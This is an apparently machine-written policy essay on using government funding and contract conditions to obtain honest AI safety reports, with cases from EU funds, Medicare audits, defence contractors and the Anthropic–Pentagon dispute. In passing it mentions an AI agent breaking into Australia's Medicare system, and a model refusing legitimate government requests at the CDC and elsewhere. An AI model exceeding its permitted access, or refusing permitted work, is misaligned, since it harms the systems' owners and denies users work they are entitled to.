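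Hungary had reformed more before the 2026 releases. Freund (2026), in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, reports that he and two other members of the European Parliament visited Budapest before the October decision and concluded that the new laws largely met the conditions, though it remained to be seen how they would work in practice. Freund had helped start the lawsuit over the 2023 release, so he had little reason to go easy on the Commission. AP described the May deal as a signal that Brussels was embracing the new government. The Commission did prefer that government, but it still made Hungary meet the milestones before paying the recovery money.

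The last steps are mostly procedural. *EU Commission Gives Preliminary Green Light to Hungary's EUR 10 bln Recovery* (Gaál, 2026) explains that a committee of national officials has four weeks from 20 November to give its opinion, after which the Commission can pay for the milestones that Hungary has met. Hungary only partly met one milestone, a report giving an interim evaluation of its tax rules. It has two months to respond, and if the Commission is still unsatisfied, it will reduce the payment in proportion. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) reports that officials expect the reduction to be "minimal".

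It is much harder to say whether the frozen money caused the reforms. Orbán's government passed a law on the courts to get part of it released, but otherwise held out for more than three years. Hungary permanently lost about €3 billion in that time, according to Daily News Hungary, and Magyar's government now wants it back. The shortage of money may have helped Magyar win, but voters had other reasons to want a new government. As in Dollar and Svensson's study, reform depended mainly on who was in power. The money and the August deadline probably explain why the new government moved so fast.

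### What made the threat work

The money for schools and hospitals was new. A recipient that thinks only about money should care equally about losing a million dollars and failing to gain a million, so new money matters mainly because it is easier for the funder to withhold. Turning a hospital away from Medicare in July 1966 took no existing payment from it, while cutting it off five years later would have disrupted a service its patients had come to expect. The Supreme Court has also been more suspicious of threats to money that states already rely on, as in *NFIB v. Sebelius*.

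A government buying AI has this advantage before it adopts a developer's model or moves to a new generation of models, but loses it once staff depend on the product, which may happen quickly. *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity*, a study of the same school grants, found that each Title I dollar raised spending by only 46 cents in the average Southern district. Local governments had apparently used much of the rest to replace their own contributions, so they soon relied even on new money.

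In both desegregation campaigns, officials could also check compliance by counting the pupils in mixed schools and seeing who shared a hospital room. Economic reform is much harder to judge, and the 2023 release of Hungary's funds led to a lawsuit partly because it is easier to confirm that a law has passed than that it is being applied. An agency that buys AI can see which test results a developer has filed, but not how safely the developer runs its laboratory, so the agency should expect developers to do what the condition requires and little more.

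Medicare's start date and the EU's August deadline gave recipients a reason to act quickly, but a country that missed the terms of one World Bank loan could hope for another. In AI contracts, award and renewal dates are natural deadlines, at least for scheduled reports.

The funder also has to be willing to lose the recipient. Federal officials showed that willingness when they cut off school districts, as did the US government when it dropped Anthropic. The World Bank, however, kept lending, and the Commission may have needed Orbán's vote. The threat is weaker if someone else will replace the money, as Wallace did in Alabama. Private customers could replace it for a frontier developer, but not for a university group that depends on public computing.

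Even a modest threat can help people inside an institution that receives aid if they already want to comply. Cascio and colleagues suggest that some school boards used the federal rules as political cover to desegregate more than the grants required, for example because running one set of schools was cheaper. A developer's safety staff could similarly cite a contract condition when arguing with colleagues who would rather publish nothing.

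## How do recipients meet the condition without reporting what matters?

A recipient can file every required report and still withhold the information the funder wanted. It can leave out the bad cases, give empty or vague answers, choose measures that make it look good, or sign a false statement. Funders miss much of this because they tend to pay more attention to whether a report arrived than to what is in it. False certification carries heavy legal penalties in the United States, but those penalties also give companies a reason to promise as little as they can.

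### Patients the auditors could not pick

Nearly every American hospital sent Medicare its quality data once money depended on it. But an official at one of the organisations that helped hospitals report pointed out to GAO that a hospital could raise its score by leaving out patients who had not received the right treatment.

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, checked whether the data hospitals reported were accurate. Each quarter an auditing firm picked five patients at random from those a hospital had reported, asked for their medical records and extracted the data again. The hospital passed if at least 80% of its answers matched the auditors'. In the first half of 2004 the typical hospital scored above 90%, and about nine in ten hospitals passed. CMS ignored the scores in the first year, but in the second it cut payments to hospitals that failed.

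Five patients' records were too few to show reliably whether a hospital had passed. GAO found that the margin of error included both a pass and a fail for a quarter to a third of hospitals. Five records usually held about 100 answers to compare. If 85 of them matched, and each answer were independent, the hospital's true accuracy could plausibly be from 78% to 92%. The real range would be wider, since a confusing record can produce several errors at once. With 50 records, the same score would give a range of about 83% to 87%, which is a clear pass. Among the other reporting systems GAO examined, most of those with independent audits reviewed at least 50 records, but they visited only selected institutions.

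The auditors chose only from the records that a hospital had submitted, so even a larger sample would not have found patients it had left out. CMS had no regular check for completeness, though it twice compared the data with hospitals' bills to Medicare. In the first year, a hospital that reported fewer patients than CMS expected could keep its full payment by sending a letter, signed by its chief executive or administrator, saying that it had treated fewer than expected. No hospital lost money as a result of that year's comparison. In the second year, CMS penalised 110 hospitals that had billed for relevant patients in any quarter for which they reported none, so a hospital could have avoided the penalty by reporting one patient and withholding the rest.

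Neither comparison covered patients with other insurance, who made up 40% to 50% of those in hospital for heart attacks and pneumonia. GAO could not estimate how many cases were missing, because nobody had collected the information. The audits therefore show how easily a hospital could have left patients out, but not how many hospitals did so.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned hospitals about staff who manipulated infection data. One worry was "overculturing", or testing patients heavily when they arrive, which can make infections look as if patients brought them in. A hospital that did this might report an unusually high share of infections present on admission. In 2017 the Health and Human Services inspector general's *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* found that almost 99% of the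 hospitals that CMS reviewed for payment year 2016 had passed. CMS took action against the six that failed. But it had not targeted any hospitals for review on the basis of unusual data. Such targeting is one of the better ways to find cheating, so without it the high pass rate is weak evidence that hospitals were reporting honestly.

### Checking a developer's incident log

An agency could audit an AI developer in much the same way, but it should sample from the developer's internal incident log rather than the reports it has received. The auditor picks log entries at random and checks whether the developer reported each one. If the developer did not report a share p of the incidents in a long log, the chance that a check of n entries finds at least one omission is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

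If the developer left out 10% of the entries, an auditor who checks five at random has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding an omission. Checking 50 raises the chance to 99.5%.

| Logged incidents left out | 5 entries checked | 50 entries checked | 300 entries checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 95% |

In the earlier worked example, a funder that caught 30% of false reports could make honest reporting the better choice for developers if it punished enough of those it caught. A check of five entries has a better than 30% chance of catching a developer that hides one incident in ten, but very little chance of catching one that hides one in a hundred.

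A careful developer would hide very little. If it leaves only the worst of 1,000 logged incidents out of its report, a random check of 50 log entries would find that incident 5% of the time. The auditor should read every entry the developer marked as serious and use the random sample to look for serious incidents marked as minor.

Auditing the incident log can't find an incident that nobody logged. Suppose 200 incidents happen in a year, and staff log 100 and report all of them. The audit finds no omissions, yet the agency has heard about only half of the incidents. OpenAI seems not to have known about its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare for up to eight weeks, so an auditor who read its whole incident log in early July would probably have found nothing about it. Audits could also make the problem worse by giving staff a reason to log less.

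Sampling the agents' raw activity is impractical when incidents are rare. If one run in a million goes wrong, a random sample of 50 runs has a one in 20,000 chance of including one that did. Auditors would do better with a list that the developer did not write, as CMS had with its hospital bills. Complaints from the owners of other computer systems could provide part of that list. With the developer's consent, an agency could also stage harmless incidents without warning the developer's monitoring staff, and count how many reach the log.

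### Blank boxes and broken links

Recipients can also leave an answer blank, which is cruder than leaving out a case but often works. Since 2021 CMS has required American hospitals to publish their prices, and it enforces the rule with fines. According to the Fierce Healthcare news report *GAO wants CMS to check whether hospitals' price transparency data are actually*, CMS began 1,287 enforcement actions against hospitals from 2021 to 2023, and 43% of them cited missing data. CMS officials told GAO that they did not routinely check whether a hospital's file was complete or its prices were right, because they thought their resources were better used on basic reporting requirements.

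Public buyers of AI have met the same problem. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about how a product works and how well it performs. Vendors must complete it to join the coalition, and some governments include it in their purchasing process. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and two of the researchers scored 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure).

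Vendors described their products' uses fairly well, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. They disclosed much less about how they had built and tested the products. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 forms contained no results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring it. Many vendors left the box for responsible AI policies empty, supplied a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

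If payment had depended only on submitting the form, all 39 vendors would have qualified. In its own review, the coalition checks mainly for completeness and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers.

Vendors had understandable reasons for holding back. Completed forms can become public through the coalition's searchable registry or public records laws, and one vendor worried that its answers could go "right into your competitor's hands". Others had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. An agency could ease the worry about competitors by keeping some answers confidential, as far as public records law allows. Where a vendor lacks the information, its contract needs a flow-down term that requires the model's developer to provide it.

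None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 staff, and no agency was withholding payment over the quality of their answers. Frontier developers have more to disclose and more staff to write the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues nonetheless suspect that any system of open-ended questions to AI companies will have similar trouble, whether or not answering is compulsory. They advise governments to treat the form as the start of a conversation, and to add audits, trials or their own tests before relying on it.

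### Numbers that flatter

A recipient that does report numbers may be able to choose which ones. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A police department or planning office would also want to know how often the reports were wrong. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. None of the results in the 39 forms came from a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare products.

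The Medicare audits gave hospitals a subtler version of this choice. Hospitals had to report ten measures and could add others. CMS first scored the accuracy of everything a hospital had sent, and scored the ten required measures separately only if the hospital failed. According to GAO, a hospital with too many errors in its required data could therefore pass if its optional data, such as whether staff had advised patients to stop smoking, had fewer errors. GAO did not report that any hospital had done this deliberately.

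An AI developer can run dozens of safety tests, vary the instructions it gives the model, and publish only the versions that came out well. Requiring developers to register their planned tests in advance, as sponsors of clinical trials must, would limit this selective reporting.

### What developers' safety reports leave out

Developers usually publish their safety information in model cards or system cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of these documents and found that more than 90% covered the technical categories, while the categories most important to safety often appeared in fewer than half. It separately reviewed cards from five leading developers and found large differences in coverage. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations, whereas Meta's card for Llama 4 put more emphasis on matters such as environmental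 footprint. Without a common format, developers can write at length about their strengths and say little about the rest.

The weakest model cards contain warnings instead of findings. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Many of their cards warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer tested for this, what failures it saw or what kind of attack made the model less safe. Such a warning is true of almost any model, so readers learn nothing from it about the particular model. How much a card discussed safety depended more on who made the model than on how many people used it.

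*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) searched the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators for discussion of child sexual abuse material. Several generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no card. Among those that did, only OpenAI's Sora models had cards with sections on the subject. The other companies may have safeguards they haven't described, but a buyer cannot tell from the cards.

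An agency might respond by scoring reports for completeness, which is cheap and easy to automate. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present test results, warns that this could encourage "safetywashing". A developer that fully documented a weak test would get a high score and could present the score as evidence that its testing is good.

Cards also miss whole models, because a developer normally writes one when it releases a model and may never write one for a model it uses only in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies should report on these models at regular intervals and give the more sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. California's quarterly summaries of in-house risks already follow this pattern.

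Developers may also write poor reports because they doubt that anyone uses them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or correction, and notes that regulators may soon receive more reports than they can handle. An agency can show a developer that someone has read its report by replying with specific questions, which costs much less than an audit.

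### Defence contractors that graded themselves

False certification is more serious than a thin report. The best-documented case close to AI involves computer security at American defence contractors. Since 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to follow federal security standards, which include 110 requirements on matters such as staff training and login protection. For most of that time, the Pentagon relied on contractors to report their own compliance.

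The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that companies were not consistently meeting the requirements. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Ten companies are a small sample, and a company can break the rules by missing a single requirement. But an agency learns little from self-assessments if it can't rely on those of any company it checks.

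In 2020 the Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to confirm that contractors were doing what they claimed. Certification is a minimum requirement for contract eligibility. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the program's three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year. Many of those with more sensitive information would need an accredited outside firm to assess them every three years, and the Pentagon would assess the most sensitive cases itself.

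The programme took years to reach suppliers. Contractors objected to the complexity and cost of the first version, and the Pentagon did not complete a simpler one until 2024. Self-assessments under the new rules began on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments were due to follow a year later. By December 2025 the programme had only 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors for an industry of about 200,000 companies, though many would not need an outside assessment. The Pentagon planned to waive the requirement if assessors ran short. GAO warned that too many waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

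On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, four months before they were due to start. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the official announcement, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Companies must still meet the security standards and assess themselves, and the government will check some of them.

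The argument about cost confuses the cost of an assessment with the cost of meeting the security standards. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 would go to the assessors. The Small Business Administration put the total cost at up to $594,000, which can include new systems and other work to meet the standards. As CSIS points out, companies that hold this information should have done that work already. A contractor that needs several hundred thousand dollars of security work before an assessment may have been overstating its security for years.

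Most contractors still grade themselves nine years after the duty began. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments on CMMC, its chief information officer told DefenseScoop. Respondents often complained about software licences, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a company that sells CMMC help and so gains if the programme survives. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, including a possible narrower restart of the outside assessments. The Pentagon had not approved any of them by 30 October.

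Cost and a shortage of assessors should be smaller obstacles for frontier AI, because there are few frontier developers. At the Pentagon's price, an assessment would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.02% of that revenue. Such a developer could afford even a far more thorough one. The timing of outside checks matters more. If an agency accepts self-assessments for years before it sends in auditors, every supplier that has exaggerated will have a strong reason to fight the audits. It would be easier to require outside checks in the first contracts, even if they covered only a few tests.

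### Does liability stop the lying?

With outside assessments on hold, the main deterrent to a false certification is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly lies about something that matters to payment owes triple damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so signing without asking anyone does not protect an executive. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

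MORSE Corp, a contractor, paid $4.6 million to settle a case about its cybersecurity, and the Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000. According to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a company can be liable for a false cybersecurity certification even if it is never hacked.

One argument that liability deters lying is the size of these sums. Suppose a small company could avoid the full $594,000 cost of compliance by lying. Honesty would be cheaper if the chance of paying were above 13%, assuming it expected to pay $4.6 million when caught, or above 68% if it expected to pay $875,000. These thresholds are probably too high, since a company that settles also pays its lawyers and may lose future contracts. The act also makes detection more likely without any work by the agency, because an engineer who knows the truth can earn a large reward for revealing it. In an AI company,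 outsiders may be able to learn of an unlogged incident only from that engineer.

Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, argue that the Pentagon's pause may increase the risk to contractors because their own statements will now face more scrutiny. They are lawyers who advise contractors, so they have some interest in giving this warning, but it is plausible because a company can no longer point to an independent assessor who agreed with its statements.

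However, the act punishes false statements but not vague ones, which gives developers a reason to be vague. A whistleblower could disprove a developer's certification that "our model refused 98% of requests for help with biological weapons", but not that "we take a rigorous approach to biological risk". Developers' lawyers will therefore prefer the vaguer wording, and larger penalties would strengthen that preference. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk was one of the things that made vendors reluctant to disclose detail. The same pressure could lead developers to weaken their safety plans, since California lets them choose their own danger thresholds and a plan that promises less is harder to violate.

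The record of defence contractors partly supports the sceptics. Contractors could already be sued over false claims in 2022, when the inspector general found all ten research contractors in violation. But both settlements came later, so contractors may not have taken the threat seriously then. Nobody has repeated the review to see whether they do now.

Liability probably deters lies about specific facts, but how specific a certificate is depends largely on who writes it. If the agency lets developers describe their safety work in their own words, the threat of a lawsuit will make their descriptions vaguer. The agency could instead set the questions, asking for the name and date of each test, the score, the number of incidents in the log and a reason for every blank. A developer would then have to give a figure, admit that it had none, or tell a lie that others could check. Forecasts and opinions,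 such as how likely a model is to cause a disaster, are better left out of the certificate, because staff will answer more frankly if a wrong guess cannot be used as evidence of fraud.

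## Who controls the condition, and whose interests does it serve?

A funding agency gets better reports when it asks precise questions, but it is not always free to choose them. AI companies have lobbied over federal purchasing terms and won several changes, some of them sensible. Officials have also used contracts and grants to put pressure on an AI developer and on states with AI laws, in both cases for purposes other than safety reporting. Published standards, independent testers and a right of appeal would make it harder for companies or officials to turn funding conditions to their own ends, though these safeguards would take some time and money.

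### How suppliers shape the terms

Only a few companies make frontier models, so an agency that rejects one developer's terms has few alternatives. The agency also tends to know much less than the developer. Even the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026, according to a GAO finding summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

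Suppliers influenced the June 2026 order on testing frontier models before President Trump signed it. According to Tillipman, the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly because of phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days. The most prominent public objection to the draft was that it would slow American developers in their race with China. Some critics also feared a voluntary review would turn into a licence.

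The critics may have been right that 90 days was too long, since the industry releases new models several times a year. But they made their case by phone, so outsiders can't tell whether officials thought 30 days was enough for the tests or simply gave in. OpenAI promised within days to cooperate, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Tillipman suggests that companies welcomed it because they expected to help write the detailed terms, and because accepting a voluntary system is the best argument against a compulsory one.

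In August officials said that the government would review only closed models for security risks, not open-weight ones, which anyone can download. They left room to change this later, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A month earlier, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter defending open-weight models, though the timing does not prove that the letter influenced the decision. The companies argued that anyone can inspect an open-weight model, while a closed one can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. That is a good argument for openness, but a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so testing before release matters at least as much for open models.

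The fight over the GSA's AI clause is easier to follow because the agency published a proposed rule and the comments on it. It had already revised an earlier draft. According to *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026), contractors thought by July that the text had improved but needed further changes. More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Two of the objections Will describes conflict. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, did not want to be responsible for models it can't control. Nvidia did not want the publishers of open-weight models to have duties when they never see an agency's data. If the GSA had accepted both arguments, nobody would have been responsible for an open-weight model running on Palantir's platform.

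The GSA largely sided with Nvidia, since the duties in its final clause apply wherever the data goes, and it softened the terms on liability. But it kept the clause, which Palantir had formally urged it to drop, and strengthened its own right to suspend a model. Some companies had warned that they might look for government work outside the GSA, but that threat works only if agencies need their products enough to buy them there.

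### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a usage policy, the part of a contract that limits what a customer may do with a model. The version for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits that Anthropic later refused to drop. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. While the limits were in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

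The Pentagon first demanded a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

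The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations to carry out. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions only if officials phoned the company in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but thinks that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product. Such uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier.

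The government went much further. Amodei publicly rejected Hegseth's ultimatum on 26 February. The next day Trump issued the government-wide ban, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and his ban on contractors. The GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, and the Treasury and other departments stopped doing business with the company within days.

Hegseth formally issued the designation in early March. Its factual basis was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after the announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government then argued that the real danger was tampering with the next version.

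Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | 2010 law on military systems | 2018 supply chain security act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Early decision | 26 March: blocked the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
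| Latest step | Permanent injunction granted | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The courts disagreed about why the government had acted. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. The appeals court majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that a constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of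 Anthropic*). Lin had examined one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Neither court doubted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it is harder to say whether officials may also label the company a security risk. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, Bot Mutiny reports. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that it will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

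For now, Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts but can sell to other agencies, and defence contractors may use Claude in work that is not for the Pentagon. MeriTalk described the same arrangement in April. According to news reports cited in Lin's August ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in about mid-April, about seven weeks after Trump's order and three weeks after Lin first blocked that order.

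This dispute was about permitted use, but it matters for safety reporting because Amodei defended the limits with what Anthropic knew from training and testing Claude. A good safety report contains the same kind of information, such as a finding that a model is too unreliable for a particular job. A developer that followed the dispute may prefer to leave such findings out. The Washington ruling is somewhat reassuring for developers, since the majority distinguished refusing a contract term from expressing a view. A reporting condition could reassure them further by stating that no official may penalise a developer for what an honest report contains.

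### Conditions aimed at every supplier

The GSA considered extending the Pentagon's demand to the whole government. Its March 2026 draft would have required AI companies to supply their technology "for any lawful government purpose", including purposes they object to or have designed their systems to prevent, according to Jacobin's *Trump’s Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards*. It is unclear whether this term remained in the final clause.

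There is a reasonable argument for some version of this term, since staff at a public health agency have legitimate questions about dangerous diseases that a chatbot built for the general public may refuse to answer. But the term would fit badly with the GSA's own reporting rule, which gives a contractor seven days to disclose a change that weakens a model's guardrails. An agency could demand that a supplier remove a safeguard and then receive a notice that it had been removed. A narrower term could let named agencies ask for specific exceptions and require the supplier to test the altered model first.

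NSPM-11, the national security memorandum on ending contracts with firms that show a pattern of conduct at odds with its AI policies, puts vaguer pressure on suppliers. According to Tillipman, it applies even when the firm is only a subcontractor. A company can easily check whether it has filed a quarterly report, but not which statements or refusals will amount to a "pattern". As a precaution, a main contractor may drop a model developer that has merely quarrelled with the administration, without any official having to make a decision that a court could review.

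### Broadband money and state AI laws

In December 2025 the Trump administration used a funding condition against reporting duties. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that Trump signed on 11 December, directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information. As far as federal law allowed, states with the identified laws would lose their share of the money left in a $42 billion broadband programme after network construction. The order also directed agencies to consider reserving other grants for states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.

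The administration had a serious argument for acting, which is that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. State deadlines for reporting an incident, for example, already differ. But Congress had passed no national reporting duty to replace state laws, so a state that yielded would have left a gap in reporting requirements. In July 2025, the Senate had also voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal to tie broadband money to state AI laws.

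The threat did not stop the states that have gone furthest. California's law took effect three weeks after the order, and New York and Illinois enacted theirs after it. The threat may have discouraged other states, but that would be hard to detect because a decision not to introduce a bill leaves little trace.

Broadband funding has little to do with AI safety. The administration chose it because states wanted the money, and a government that favoured safety reporting could be tempted to do the same. In 2024 Bullock and colleagues expected courts to let a president put safety conditions into all federal AI contracts. A later president could use the same power to require suppliers to disclose less. Conditions that Congress has written into law are harder to reverse, so supporters of safety reporting have a reason to prefer them even when an executive order would be quicker.

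### When the government keeps the results secret

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June that CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. Its tests continued, so only the government was still learning about the models.

Some secrecy is necessary to keep test questions from developers and details of a model's cyber abilities from attackers. Neither reason justifies hiding which models CAISI has tested, what kinds of danger it looked for, or whether a developer corrected the faults it found.

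Secrecy makes both kinds of capture harder to notice. An agency might overlook a bad result because its staff depend on the model, or it might be harsher on a company that has criticised the president than on a friendly one with the same result. An outsider needs to see the result to spot the first kind, and needs to compare the two companies' results to spot the second.

Secrecy also weakens the threat to withhold money. In the earlier example of an agency that would have to replace a costly model, the threat was credible only because twenty other suppliers were watching. If the agency punishes in secret, it deters none of them and does better to keep paying. It could avoid this by announcing that it had withheld a payment and why, without publishing the safety report.

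### What the remedies would cost

A published standard is the easiest protection to adopt. ARI wants the government to set safety standards with advice from developers, and to protect penalties from "political whims". If officials had proposed the 90-day testing period in public, they would have faced some pressure to explain why they cut it. The main drawback is delay. The GSA's clause took about seven months from the March draft to its starting date, whereas the June order gave officials until 1 August to produce a testing framework. Public consultation also favours companies that can pay people to write comments, so an agency would need to seek out other views.

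Tillipman's plan would use accredited independent assessors, so that neither the developer nor a single government office controlled the results. ARI doubts that there are enough such firms, and thinks the government has to do the assessments itself until there are. The Pentagon's cybersecurity programme also had too few assessors.

Paying for assessments is a smaller problem than deciding who chooses the assessor. As a rough illustration, ten specialists at $400,000 a year each would cost $4 million. If they examined four models a year, each assessment would cost $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold for a large developer. A firm that a developer hires and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, while one that depends on an agency may want to please its officials. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and CAISI could assign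 assessors at random. But developers would then have to show their most valuable secrets to firms they didn't choose, and each additional firm with access would be another target for spies.

The government could also use its federally funded research and development centres, which are laboratories and institutes that outside organisations run for a sponsoring agency. They include most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The centres can handle classified and commercially secret data, some have very large computers, and federal rules restrict them from competing with private companies. They would be well placed to resist pressure from suppliers. But testing would require money that their sponsors may prefer to spend on other research, and the centres would have to recruit people whom AI developers can pay far more.

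These centres are less protected from officials. After Trump's order in February, the part of the Energy Department that oversees nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, according to Lin's August ruling. A centre whose sponsor can stop its work so quickly would find it hard to publish a result that embarrassed the administration. Congress could reduce this risk by funding the tests separately for several years at a time, though it would then have less control over a centre that did them badly.

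Written reasons and a right of appeal would do most to restrain officials. The June order requires the government to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and gives developers no right to challenge them. Anthropic did not see Michael's memorandum until 19 March, after it had sued. If the Pentagon had sent it the memorandum before acting, the company could have explained that it had no access to deployed models, and officials would have had to defend or drop their claim to the contrary before the company was harmed.

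Appeals can be slow. The San Francisco court took 171 days to reach its main ruling, and the Washington court took 200 although it had agreed to hurry. An agency can't wait that long if someone has stolen a model's weights, so it should be able to suspend the model at once and hear the developer's objections within, say, two weeks. The reviewer should be independent of the official who made the decision. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its own designation on 3 June.

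A dispute over a missing safety report is much simpler. The Energy Department's AI clause already provides for written notice and time to correct a failure before the department withholds payment, and existing boards of contract appeals can hear disputes about the money. The agency should hold the disputed payment during an appeal. If it paid in the meantime, developers would have a reason to prolong every appeal. Holding the payment mainly hurts small suppliers, which may need the money before they can prove they were right.

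All these procedures work only if officials use them. Trump's order against Anthropic did not apply a published standard, and no assessor had found a fault in Claude that would have justified the order. A court had to stop the government-wide ban. Congress could make such episodes less likely by passing a law that specifies which reporting failures can lead to a penalty, sets the size of the penalty, and bars officials from extending it to a company's unrelated business.
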